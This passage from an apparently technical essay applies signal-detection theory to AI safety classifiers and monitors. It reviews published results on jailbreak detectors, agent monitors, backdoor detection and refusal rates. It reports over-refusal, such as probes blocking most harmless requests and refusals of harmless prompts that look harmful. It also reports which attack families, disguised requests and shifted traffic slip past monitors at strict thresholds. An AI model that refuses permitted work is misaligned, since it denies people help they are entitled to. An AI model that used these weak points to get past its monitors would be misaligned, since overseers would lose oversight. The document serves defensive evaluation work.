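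Neyman and Pearson's central result, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, is that when both hypotheses are fully specified, no test detects more than a likelihood-ratio test with the same false-alarm rate. Both approaches therefore use the likelihood ratio and differ only in how they set the cut-off. In the equal-variance model, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so a false-alarm budget of F* puts the threshold at −z(F*). An engineer can find this threshold from benign traffic alone, without knowing d', the base rate or the cost of a miss.

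Every false-alarm budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With a d' of 3 and one harmful request in 1,000, a 0.1% budget puts the threshold at 3.09, where the likelihood ratio is about 118. That threshold minimizes expected loss only if a miss is 999/118, or about 8, times as bad as a false alarm. A company that considers a miss 100 times as bad should therefore accept more false alarms or get a better classifier.

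Another common rule picks the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is H − F. Lowering the threshold slightly raises both H and F, and the ratio of the increase in H to the increase in F is the likelihood ratio at that point. J therefore peaks where the likelihood ratio is 1. In the equal-variance model, this is the midpoint between the harmful and benign means, whatever the base rate and the costs.

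Youden wrote in 1950 that his index, J, treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this holds only when half the population has the condition, because J gives equal weight to the two error rates rather than to individual errors. If only one person in 1,000 is ill, a one-point change in the false-alarm rate affects 999 times as many people as a one-point change in the miss rate, so J counts each miss as much as 999 false alarms. Smits points out that an oncologist using the index would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease was more common in men.

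The table compares the three rules for a classifier with a d' of 3 and one harmful request in 1,000:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Flags that are correct | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, that would justify the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, with a miss 100 times as costly | 1.2% | 77% | 6% | 100 |
| False-alarm budget of 0.1% | 0.1% | 46% | 32% | 8 |
| Youden's rule | 6.7% | 93% | 1.4% | 999 |

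Smits accepts Youden's rule for screening when the disease is rare and a positive result leads only to a doctor's visit. A company that refuses flagged requests outright would need a stronger justification for flagging 6.7% of legitimate ones. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes a generalised index that multiplies specificity (1 − F) by a weight calculated from the base rate and the costs. This weight equals β, so maximising the generalised index gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost.

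### Can any threshold meet the target?

Suppose a company wants to catch at least a share H* of harmful items while flagging at most a share F* of benign ones. In the equal-variance model, the false-alarm limit requires a threshold of at least −z(F*), and the detection target requires one of at most d' − z(H*). A threshold can satisfy both only if the first number is no larger than the second, so the classifier needs

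d' ≥ z(H*) − z(F*).

For 90% detection at 1% false alarms, the required d' is 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.6. With a d' of 4, any threshold between 2.33 and 2.72 standard deviations above the benign mean would meet the target. With a d' of 3, no threshold would. The table gives the required d' for other targets:

| Detection rate wanted | At most 10% false alarms | At most 1% | At most 0.1% | At most 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
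| 80% | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

These values are high by the standards of other fields. Scurich and colleagues reproduce a list of published d' values that includes 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 2.0 for a common blood test for prostate cancer and between 1.5 and 2.7 for polygraphs. They note that values of 3 or more are rare.

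Medical researchers use similar arithmetic to judge whether genetic risk scores are good enough for screening. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* assumes bell curves with equal standard deviations and converts the distance between their means into the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. By the standard in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, a test that detects 80% of cases at that false-alarm rate (d' of about 2.5) is good, and one that detects 15% (d' of about 0.6) is poor.

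If the company has the actual scores, it can run the test without assuming they follow bell curves. Suppose it has 10,000 benign and 1,000 harmful test items, and it wants 90% detection at 0.1% false alarms. That allows 10 false alarms, so the engineer puts the threshold at the eleventh-highest benign score, flags everything above it and counts the harmful items flagged. If there are at least 900, this threshold meets the target, and the measured ROC curve passes through or above it. If there are fewer, no threshold meets the target, because a higher one wouldn't catch any more harmful items and a lower one would produce more than 10 false alarms. The company then has to change the classifier, its inputs or the target.

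Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found a case where a new threshold would have been enough. In an audit commissioned by a consulting firm, he tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. He counted a message as flagged if the service recommended any action. On 236 synthetic English messages about gambling harm, the service missed 14.4% of the harmful ones and flagged no harmless ones. But its risk score had an AUC of 1.000, so every harmful message scored higher than every harmless one. A suitable threshold on that score would have caught all the harmful messages with no false alarms, at least in this sample.

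Youden's index can rule out a target even without the full ROC curve. The best J is the largest value of H − F at any threshold, so no threshold can meet a target whose H* − F* is larger. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three language models to detect toxic text and tested each on 100 harmful and 100 benign items. At its Youden threshold, the classifier based on GPT-2 caught 85 harmful items and wrongly flagged 25 benign ones, for a J of 0.60. With that J, it could catch at most 61% of the harmful items at 1% false alarms. A target of 90% detection at 1% false alarms needs a J of 0.89, so no threshold could reach it on these items. The classifier based on BERT had a J of 0.80, which also rules out the target, while the one based on Llama-3.1-8B had a J of 0.97, which does not rule it out.

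### How many test items does it take?

A measured ROC curve is an estimate, and it is least certain at very low false-alarm rates. If the true false-alarm rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n benign items is (1 − F)^n. For F = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% when n reaches 2,995. A company that wants to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is under 0.1% therefore needs to test about 3,000 benign items and see no false alarms.

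Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the rule that if an event does not occur in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. They were writing for surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications, but the rule applies equally to classifiers. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 100 benign items, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3%.

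In Tuzhykov's audit, the service flagged none of roughly 115 harmless English messages about payment fraud. If its false-alarm rate were truly zero, all of its flags would be correct at any base rate. But the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to 3.2%. Using this upper limit and the lower limit for the detection rate, Tuzhykov calculates that as few as 19.5% of flags might be correct if 1% of messages were harmful, and as few as 73% if 10% were.

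Three thousand items is a bare minimum, because a good classifier can easily fail the test. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 3,000 items. With 30,000 items, the test could still show a rate under 0.1% with up to 20 false alarms, and the same classifier would pass about 92% of the time.

Using the same benign items to choose the threshold creates a further problem. Putting it at the eleventh-highest of 10,000 scores gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1% on those items, but the true rate would exceed 0.1% in about 58% of such samples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes how to choose a higher-ranked score so that the true rate stays within the allowed rate with a stated probability. To be at least 95% sure, the engineer would use the fifth-highest score, which allows only four false alarms.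 For a classifier with a d' of 3, this margin would lower the typical detection rate from about 46% to 39%.

Some other guarantees need far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen one by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of benign items. With 3,000 items and 95% confidence, the bound allows an excess of 2.5 percentage points, far too much for a 0.1% false-alarm budget. Reducing the allowed excess to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million items.

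None of these methods guarantees that the classifier catches much harm. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for detecting phishing emails, limits how often legitimate messages trigger each level of response but explicitly does not guarantee detection. Such a guarantee requires harmful test items, and *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows how to use them to calculate high-probability limits on the miss rate at a chosen threshold. The limits can be wide. If a classifier catches 95 of 100 harmful items, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 89% to 98%, so the classifier might not meet a 90% target.

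All these calculations assume that future traffic resembles the test set. When it doesn't, error rates can change by more than sampling error alone can explain. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), one threshold flagged none of 192 benign replies during calibration but 36% of benign replies from new tasks.

### Setting the threshold at the lowest-scoring harmful item

A cautious operator might lower the threshold until the classifier catches every harmful item in the test set. Kezins and colleagues tried this and compared the results with Youden's rule. Their reported precision and recall imply the following false-alarm rates:

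| Classifier | Detection at Youden's threshold | False alarms | Detection at the lowest harmful score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 6% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 25% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 3% | 100% | 3% |

Catching the last 14 harmful items with BERT meant flagging 53 more benign ones, and catching the last 15 with GPT-2 meant flagging 58 more. Llama didn't have to flag any more benign items because its Youden threshold already caught every harmful one.

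Even with no misses on 100 items, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%, by the same 3/n rule. On average, a new harmful item has about a 1-in-101 chance of scoring below the lowest of 100 earlier ones, if it comes from the same source. When Kezins and colleagues scored 10,000 known harmful items, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. The zero-miss thresholds were higher, at 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80, so each classifier would have missed at least one of these items.

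The operator could lower the threshold again to catch these items, but would have to keep lowering it as further testing found harmful items with even lower scores. Under the equal-variance model with a d' of 3, the lowest of 100 harmful scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the harmful mean, and a threshold there flags 31% of benign items. The lowest of 10,000 is about 3.9 standard deviations below the mean, and a threshold there flags 80%. A single benign item mislabelled as harmful could lower the threshold even further.

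## Do the scores of real classifiers follow the model?

Published results for several real detectors show that the equal-variance model is fairly accurate near the middle of the ROC curve but can be badly wrong at the strict thresholds that safety classifiers need.

### When one group of scores is more spread out

Keep the benign mean at 0 and the benign standard deviation at 1, and let the harmful scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The false-alarm rate is still Φ(−t), but the detection rate is now Φ((μ − t)/σ). Substituting t = −z(F) gives the unequal-variance model:

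z(H) = a + b·z(F), with a = μ/σ and b = 1/σ.

Here b is the benign standard deviation divided by the harmful one. In z-values the ROC curve is still a straight line, and its slope is b, which is why *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reads the ratio of the two spreads directly off the plot. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has mean μ and variance 1 + σ², so

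AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)) = Φ(a/√(1 + b²)).

If a = 2 and b = 1.5, the harmful scores have a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of only 0.67. The AUC is Φ(2/√3.25), or 0.87. At 1% false alarms, z(H) is 2 − 1.5 × 2.33 = −1.49, so the classifier catches about 7% of harmful items. An equal-variance classifier with the same AUC has a d' of 1.57 and would catch about 22%. The first classifier catches fewer because its harmful scores are so close together that a threshold passing 99% of benign items is above nearly all of them.

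If the harmful scores are more spread out than the benign ones, the error goes the other way. All three classifiers in this table have an AUC of 0.87:

| False-alarm rate | Detection, b = 1.5 | Detection, b = 1 | Detection, b = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% | 23% |
| 1% | 7% | 22% | 41% |
| 10% | 53% | 61% | 68% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% | 91% |

The classifier that is worst at 1% false alarms is the best at 50%, so the AUC alone can't show which one to use.

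Unequal spreads also undermine d' as a measure of discrimination. Subtracting z(F) from both sides of the model gives

z(H) − z(F) = a + (b − 1)·z(F).

The left side is the usual formula for d'. Unless b is 1, it depends on F, and therefore on the threshold. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, raising the threshold until false alarms fall from 10% to 1% lowers the computed d' from 1.36 to 0.84. An engineer might conclude that the classifier had got worse, although no score had changed. For the classifier with b = 0.67, the same drop in false alarms raises the computed d' from 1.76 to 2.11. It is therefore risky to compare d' between models that flag at very different rates, like Llama and OLMo in Hu's data.

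One remedy is the index d_a, which equals a·√(2/(1 + b²)) and does not depend on the threshold. But it also equals √2 times z(AUC), so it gives no more information than the AUC about detection at 1% false alarms. Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate is safer because it requires no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, did this for 15 language models. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model itself refused. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply then caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' refusals.

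### Mixtures of attacks

The unequal-variance model still assumes that harmful scores form a single bell curve. Harmful traffic contains both blatant and disguised requests, and a classifier may score them very differently.

Suppose that half of harmful requests are blatant, with a mean score of 4, and half are disguised, with a mean of 1. All standard deviations are 1. The overall detection rate is the average of the two groups' rates:

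H = ½Φ(4 − t) + ½Φ(1 − t).

| False-alarm rate | Blatant requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 84% | 92% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 39% | 69% |
| 1% | 95% | 9% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2% | 42% |

Each group alone would give a straight line with a slope of 1 in z-values, but the mixture gives a curve whose slope is about 0.71 between the first two rows and 0.34 between the last two. Someone who measured only the 1% row would calculate a d' of 2.38 and predict 86% detection at 10% false alarms. The true figure is 69%, because the threshold for 1% false alarms already catches nearly all the blatant requests, and lowering it can add only disguised ones.

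The overall detection rate also depends on the share of harmful requests that are blatant. If attackers stopped sending blatant requests, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate would fall from 52% to 9% with no change in the classifier.

### Slopes in language models that answer factual questions

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Jon-Paul Cacioli fitted the unequal-variance model to language models' answers to factual questions, not to safety data. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers. Temperature here is the setting for how randomly a model picks its words, not the constant used in temperature scaling. Correct answers counted as signal and incorrect ones as noise. The score was the average log-probability the model assigned to its own answer.

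The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, and the main reported range is 0.52 to 0.84. Scores for correct answers were therefore more spread out than scores for incorrect ones. Cacioli suggests that a model's correct answers draw on both well-learned and barely learned facts, whereas its wrong answers are guesses of middling probability. Slopes in human memory experiments are similar, at about 0.80.

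The scores also don't quite follow normal distributions, which is harder to allow for than a straight line with a slope below 1. If they did, the slope should match the ratio of the two spreads, fitted directly. For Mistral on one question set, both were 0.57. For the version of Llama 3 without instruction training, the slope was 0.78 but the direct fit gave 1.17, which would mean that scores varied more for incorrect answers than for correct ones.

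Changing the temperature affected both the criterion and the AUC, although Cacioli had expected it to move only the criterion. For the Llama model without instruction training, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c from −2.51 to −1.43 and increased the AUC from 0.75 to 0.86. The share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%, so the higher AUC doesn't reflect greater knowledge. Temperature changes which answers the model writes, so each setting produced a different set of items to score. In a hearing test, by contrast, the tone stays the same when the listener becomes more cautious.

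### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

The most detailed evidence on safety detectors at strict thresholds concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five detectors on four open language models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. Four of the detectors use the inside of the language model:

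- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with a stored set of benign and malicious examples.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples. A gradient shows how the model's weights would have to change to make a given reply more likely.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- A linear probe learns its weights from the same examples that MTK stores.

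The fifth, a baseline, measures perplexity, or how improbable the text looks to a language model.

The researchers set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat. MTK's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On WildChat, the other collection of real users' prompts, the Dolly thresholds gave more than 5% false alarms in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

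A threshold set on only 200 Dolly prompts is subject to chance, but chance alone would rarely push the actual false-alarm rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it produced fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Dolly prompts also served as examples of benign text for MTK and the probe, and they received lower scores than real users' prompts. If the whole benign distribution had shifted upwards, MTK's results would correspond to a shift of 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations.

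Resetting the thresholds using real users' prompts brought false alarms back to roughly 5% but also reduced detection. With Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier rate had depended on a threshold that flagged nearly a quarter of ordinary ToxicChat prompts.

Each range in the table covers the four language models. In the last three columns, the benign prompts used both to set and to test the thresholds come from ToxicChat.

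| Detector | False alarms on ToxicChat with the 5% threshold from Dolly | Mean AUC | Mean detection, 5% budget | Mean detection, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12–27% | 0.91–0.96 | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| Linear probe | 12–20% | 0.88–0.95 | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| GradSafe | 8–30% | 0.79–0.95 | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 3–10% | 0.59–0.93 | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Perplexity | 12–17% | 0.52–0.60 | 12–25% | 9–17% |

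At the 1% false-alarm budget, no internal detector had a mean detection rate above 41.6%, although the highest mean AUC was 0.962. MTK on Llama 3 had that AUC but detected only 17.4%, at an actual false-alarm rate of 0.6%. An equal-variance curve with the same AUC would give about 50% detection at that rate.

Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two reasons for low detection. In a ranking failure, the attacks don't score above benign prompts. On Llama 3, HiddenDetect had an AUC of 0.09 for the SAA attack family, which means a randomly chosen benign prompt outscored a randomly chosen attack about 91% of the time. In an operating-point failure, the attacks outscore most benign prompts but still fall below the threshold. MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for the same family and model, yet it caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% false-positive budget. The equal-variance model would predict more than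 half from that AUC.

MTK's results on Llama 2 show how this can happen. It caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The scores of the prompts it missed at the first threshold must lie in a narrow band just below it, an extreme version of the bunched scores with b = 1.5. All 500 prompts were variations on a single request, which could explain the bunching. But when the researchers built 850 prompts of the same type from different requests, MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3.

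For a detector that fails in this way, lowering the threshold slightly can help a great deal if the operator can tolerate the extra false alarms. It does not help when false alarms are limited to 1%, because MTK caught no SAA prompts on either Llama model at that limit. Even at 1%, the crude perplexity baseline caught all SAA prompts on three of the four language models, though it performed poorly on most other attack families.

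Changing the detector's stored examples had a different effect, because it altered the scores themselves. MTK compares each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples resembling SAA, none of which were in the test, and set a new 5% threshold each time:

| Language model | SAA caught before | SAA caught after | Other families caught before | Other families caught after |
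|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

As a control, the researchers replaced the same 200 examples with ordinary malicious prompts. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, this left SAA detection at about 1% or less, so the improvement there came from the examples' resemblance to SAA. On Mistral, the replacement made detection of the other eleven families collapse. Even randomly redrawing the stored examples could move Mistral's detection of SAA anywhere from 0% to 100%. A detector's published result may therefore depend heavily on a favorable random draw. The random seeds in MTK's released settings ranked first or second of about 50 by mean AUC on all four models, and the researchers draw no conclusion about why its developers chose them.

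The study has limits. The language models are old and small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some of the detectors are adaptations of the originals. The attackers didn't adapt to the detectors, so determined attackers would probably do better. Detection here means flagging an attack prompt, whether or not the attack would have worked. When the researchers read 40 replies that an automatic judge had classed as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of practical harm.

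### Other safety monitors depart in the other direction

Two operating points give a rough estimate of a monitor's slope. MTK's average detection rate on Llama 2 was 12.5% at a 1.4% false alarm rate and 57.0% at 5.4%, which gives a slope of about 2.2. The estimate is rough because the two false alarm rates are based on 7 and 27 false alarms.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports results for AI agent monitors that imply a slope well below 1. On 762 requests unlike those used to develop it, a monitor combining activations with the agent's visible behaviour caught 70.7% of harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 2.1%, and 77.4% at a rate of 7.2%. These points imply a slope of about 0.36. With a slope of 1, the same increase in false alarms would have raised detection to 87%. Evidently some harmful cases score very high while others score about the same as benign ones, like the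 blatant and disguised requests in the invented mixture.

This monitor does better at strict thresholds than the equal-variance model predicts. For the monitor's AUC of 0.943, that model gives about 57% detection at a 2.1% false-alarm rate. But the monitor's detection rate rises little when the threshold is lowered. The study's target was at least 80% detection within both a 5% and a 10% false-alarm budget, and the monitor missed it at both. On another benchmark, a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 detected 64% at the threshold set for the 5% budget and 74% at the threshold set for 10%.

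The equal-variance model performs better when both kinds of error matter equally. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, asked fourteen small models whether a request was safe in the situation shown in a photograph. One request was for the best camera settings for moving trains, paired with a photo taken either above a rail yard or on the track. Half of the scenes were unsafe.

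Two of the best classifiers on this benchmark had AUCs of about 0.86. For that AUC, the equal-variance model predicts that the best single threshold would label 77.7% of scenes correctly, and the actual figures were 79.0% and 79.1%. According to Barrios and Barrios, this small gap means the model slightly overstates the overlap between harmful and benign scores. The classifiers' default thresholds gave only 69.8% and 72.8%, so moving to the best threshold would have raised accuracy by about 9 and 6 percentage points.

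An operator interested in balanced accuracy could therefore rely on d' here. An operator who can accept at most 1% false alarms would have to measure the ROC curve at that rate, with enough benign items to do so.

### When the traffic changes

New traffic can shift all the scores together, or it can bring the harmful and benign scores closer to each other. Moving the threshold fully fixes only the first problem.

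*SpecGuard* (2026) gives a fairly clear example of the first case, though not from harm classification. It detects backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, by measuring how often the model accepts words proposed by a smaller helper model. On clean prompts, the average acceptance rate was about 0.68 for news summaries and 0.83 for school mathematics, so a threshold chosen for one would be wrong for the other. With a trigger present, the average rate was far below the clean scores in all four domains tested. Detection was hardest on the summaries, where the AUC was still 0.874.

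*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers of malicious prompts separated harmful from benign prompts less well on datasets that were not in their training data. A classifier trained on Llama 3.1's activations had an AUC of 0.997 on test items from the same datasets as its training data. When the researchers held out whole datasets and tested on those, the AUC fell to 0.912. Under the equal-variance model, d' would fall from 3.9 to 1.9. The classifier had partly learned to recognise the datasets, and moving the threshold cannot restore the lost separation.

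A stricter threshold can also reduce detections without keeping false alarms low. For Luna, one of the models in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, raising the threshold until it gave no alarms in calibration cut detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Even then, 7.8% of benign replies from new tasks scored above the threshold, which was more than the false-alarm target allowed.

An operator could try to adjust the threshold automatically as traffic changes. Barrios and Barrios tested a rule that sets the threshold at the average score of each batch and needs no labels. It worked quite well on their main benchmark when half the scenes were unsafe, recovering a median of 66% of the accuracy that the best threshold could add. When only one scene in ten was unsafe, it recovered 31%. The average can rise because the classifier gives this traffic higher scores, whether or not it is harmful,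 or because more of the traffic is harmful, and the rule can't distinguish the two.

### Routine and borderline benign items

The measured separation also depends on which benign items the tester chooses. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, scored prompts by whether a language model's uncertainty about the next word tended to rise or fall as it processed them. The score had a mean AUC of 0.94 on both Llama and Qwen when the benign prompts came from two general collections. When the researchers kept the same harmful prompts but used benign ones written in a similar style, the mean AUC fell to about 0.35 on both models, so the benign prompts usually scored higher than the harmful ones. On a third model, Gemma, it fell from 0.76 to 0.44. The researchers conclude that the score responds to how a prompt is built rather than to whether it is harmful.

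*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched by subject, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. The probes had been trained on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, where their AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 across five language models. On the matched pairs, their AUC was 0.701 to 0.860. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

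Refitting the thresholds on other matched pairs helped only partly, as the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still between 23% and 33%. The equal-variance model predicts a lowest possible error of 22% to 35% for AUCs in this range, so here too the model is about right near the middle of the curve.

The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a deployed classifier receives requests individually and has to use one threshold for every subject. A harmless request about malware can score higher than a harmful one about something else.

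Probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts less well on a new test set, even when both sets contain alarming but harmless prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which different people wrote using a different method. The AUCs for four language models ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, and the lowest was barely above the 0.64 of a simple text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The threshold had not been tuned, so some of these false alarms were avoidable, but the AUCs show that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped heavily.

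*PIDS-Bench* tested whether tuning the threshold would be enough for three trained detectors of prompt injection. It tried each detector's full range of thresholds, with two targets: at most 10% false alarms on difficult benign prompts, and an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. None of the three detectors had a threshold that met both targets.

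Benign items can also make a test too easy. In the photograph benchmark that Barrios and Barrios examined, safe and unsafe images came from different sources. A rule based only on size, which labeled an image unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels, was right 82.3% of the time and matched or beat six of seven commercial models. On a corrected set of images, where size did not predict the label, the rule was right exactly half the time.

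Most real traffic is routine, so a test made up entirely of borderline requests would overstate the false alarms that users experience. But even a few borderline requests matter at a strict threshold. Suppose that harmful requests have a mean score of 4, and that 98% of benign requests have a mean of 0 and 2% have a mean of 3. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the routine requests gives 2.5% on all benign requests. Bringing this down to 1% requires raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.11, which lowers detection from 95% to 81%. Including the borderline requests lowers the AUC only from 0.998 to 0.993. At the higher threshold, about 90% of the false alarms would be on borderline requests, which might come from security researchers or biologists.

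### Languages

A classifier may give higher or lower scores to everything in a given language, or it may be worse at separating harmful from benign text in that language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a cause of the first problem. A classifier can learn a shortcut and raise the harm score just because text is in a non-Latin script. Benign prompts in that script would produce more false alarms at any threshold shared across languages. HaloGuard's developers tried to remove the shortcut through their training data, and they report false alarms and misses separately for each language.

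The right threshold varied between languages in two studies of general text classification, neither of which used safety data. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a language model sorted requests into categories in many languages. The confidence level above which at most 5% of its answers were wrong was 0.52 for English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a single threshold missed its accuracy target in the harder languages and exceeded it in the easier ones. Separate thresholds met the target in every language, but in some they sent far more items to human reviewers. A separate threshold can correct for shifted scores, but weaker separation still leads to extra reviews.

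For safety classifiers, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, tested eleven existing models on queries written directly in 13 language settings. The plain queries stated their purpose openly. In the harder set, the harmful queries read like professional enquiries, and the benign ones mentioned harmful subjects for a legitimate purpose. The d' values below are calculated from the reported rates:

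| Classifier | Plain queries: detection / false alarms | d' | Harder queries: detection / false alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% / 22% | 1.2 | 21% / 2% | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% / 4% | 1.2 | 16% / 1% | 1.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% / 3% | 1.5 | 3% / 1% | 0.4 |
| DuoGuard | 35% / 19% | 0.5 | 21% / 10% | 0.5 |

PolyGuard-Qwen's detection rate fell by more than two thirds, but its false alarm rate fell too and its d' stayed the same, so the professional wording seems to have lowered all its scores. If its slope is close to 1, a lower threshold would bring it back to about 68% detection at 22% false alarms. Llama Guard 3, however, lost most of its discrimination, so a lower threshold would do little for it. These d' values are approximate because the published rates are rounded and the slopes are unknown. They also pool all the languages, which could hide large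 differences between languages.

English results are often a poor guide to other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of safety classifiers it tested scored highest in English. Chatbots' own refusals follow this pattern less consistently. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 combinations of model and settings. In 22 of these, the model gave unsafe replies most often in English. Across the Grok models, the rate of unsafe replies was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and failure to understand the prompts explained very little of the difference.

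Some of the differences between languages came from the test itself. Zhang and colleagues found a few prompts mistranslated so badly that the request no longer matched the English version. If such a prompt is now harmless but still labeled harmful, a classifier that correctly gives it a low score will appear to have missed a harmful prompt.

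## Which changes to a language model move only its criterion, and which improve discrimination?

A chatbot can act as its own safety classifier by declining harmful requests. Its developer can influence these refusals by writing a system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before the user's message), altering the model's activations while it runs, or training it further. Any of these can reduce harmful answers, either by improving discrimination or just by making the model more likely to refuse overall.

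### Refusals as hits and false alarms

Refusing a harmful request counts as a hit, and refusing a safe one counts as a false alarm. The usual formulas then give d' and c for the refusals, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily. However, an ordinary chatbot doesn't output a score, so nobody can adjust its threshold directly. Only an experiment can show whether a given change moves c alone.

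Searching for stock refusal phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such a search with a judgment of the whole reply. For GPT-5 mini, the search gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Claude Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because Opus tends to refuse in a conversational tone.

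A refusal may also come from a system other than the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused nearly three quarters of the refusals, and retraining the model would not prevent those.

### System prompts mostly move the criterion

Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the requests fixed and changed only the system prompt. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different instruction for the model: answer directly, refuse harmful requests, ask about unclear ones, rely on evidence, put higher-priority instructions first, distrust quoted text, offer safe alternatives, or treat harmful text as material to analyse. They wrote each family at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named a priority, such as being "safety-first", an explicit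 one stated when to apply it, and the clearest also explained what to do in doubtful cases. Three wordings of each version made 72 prompts.

Ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received far fewer.

For each factor, the table gives partial η², which is the variation the factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

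| Factor | Partial η² for d' | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
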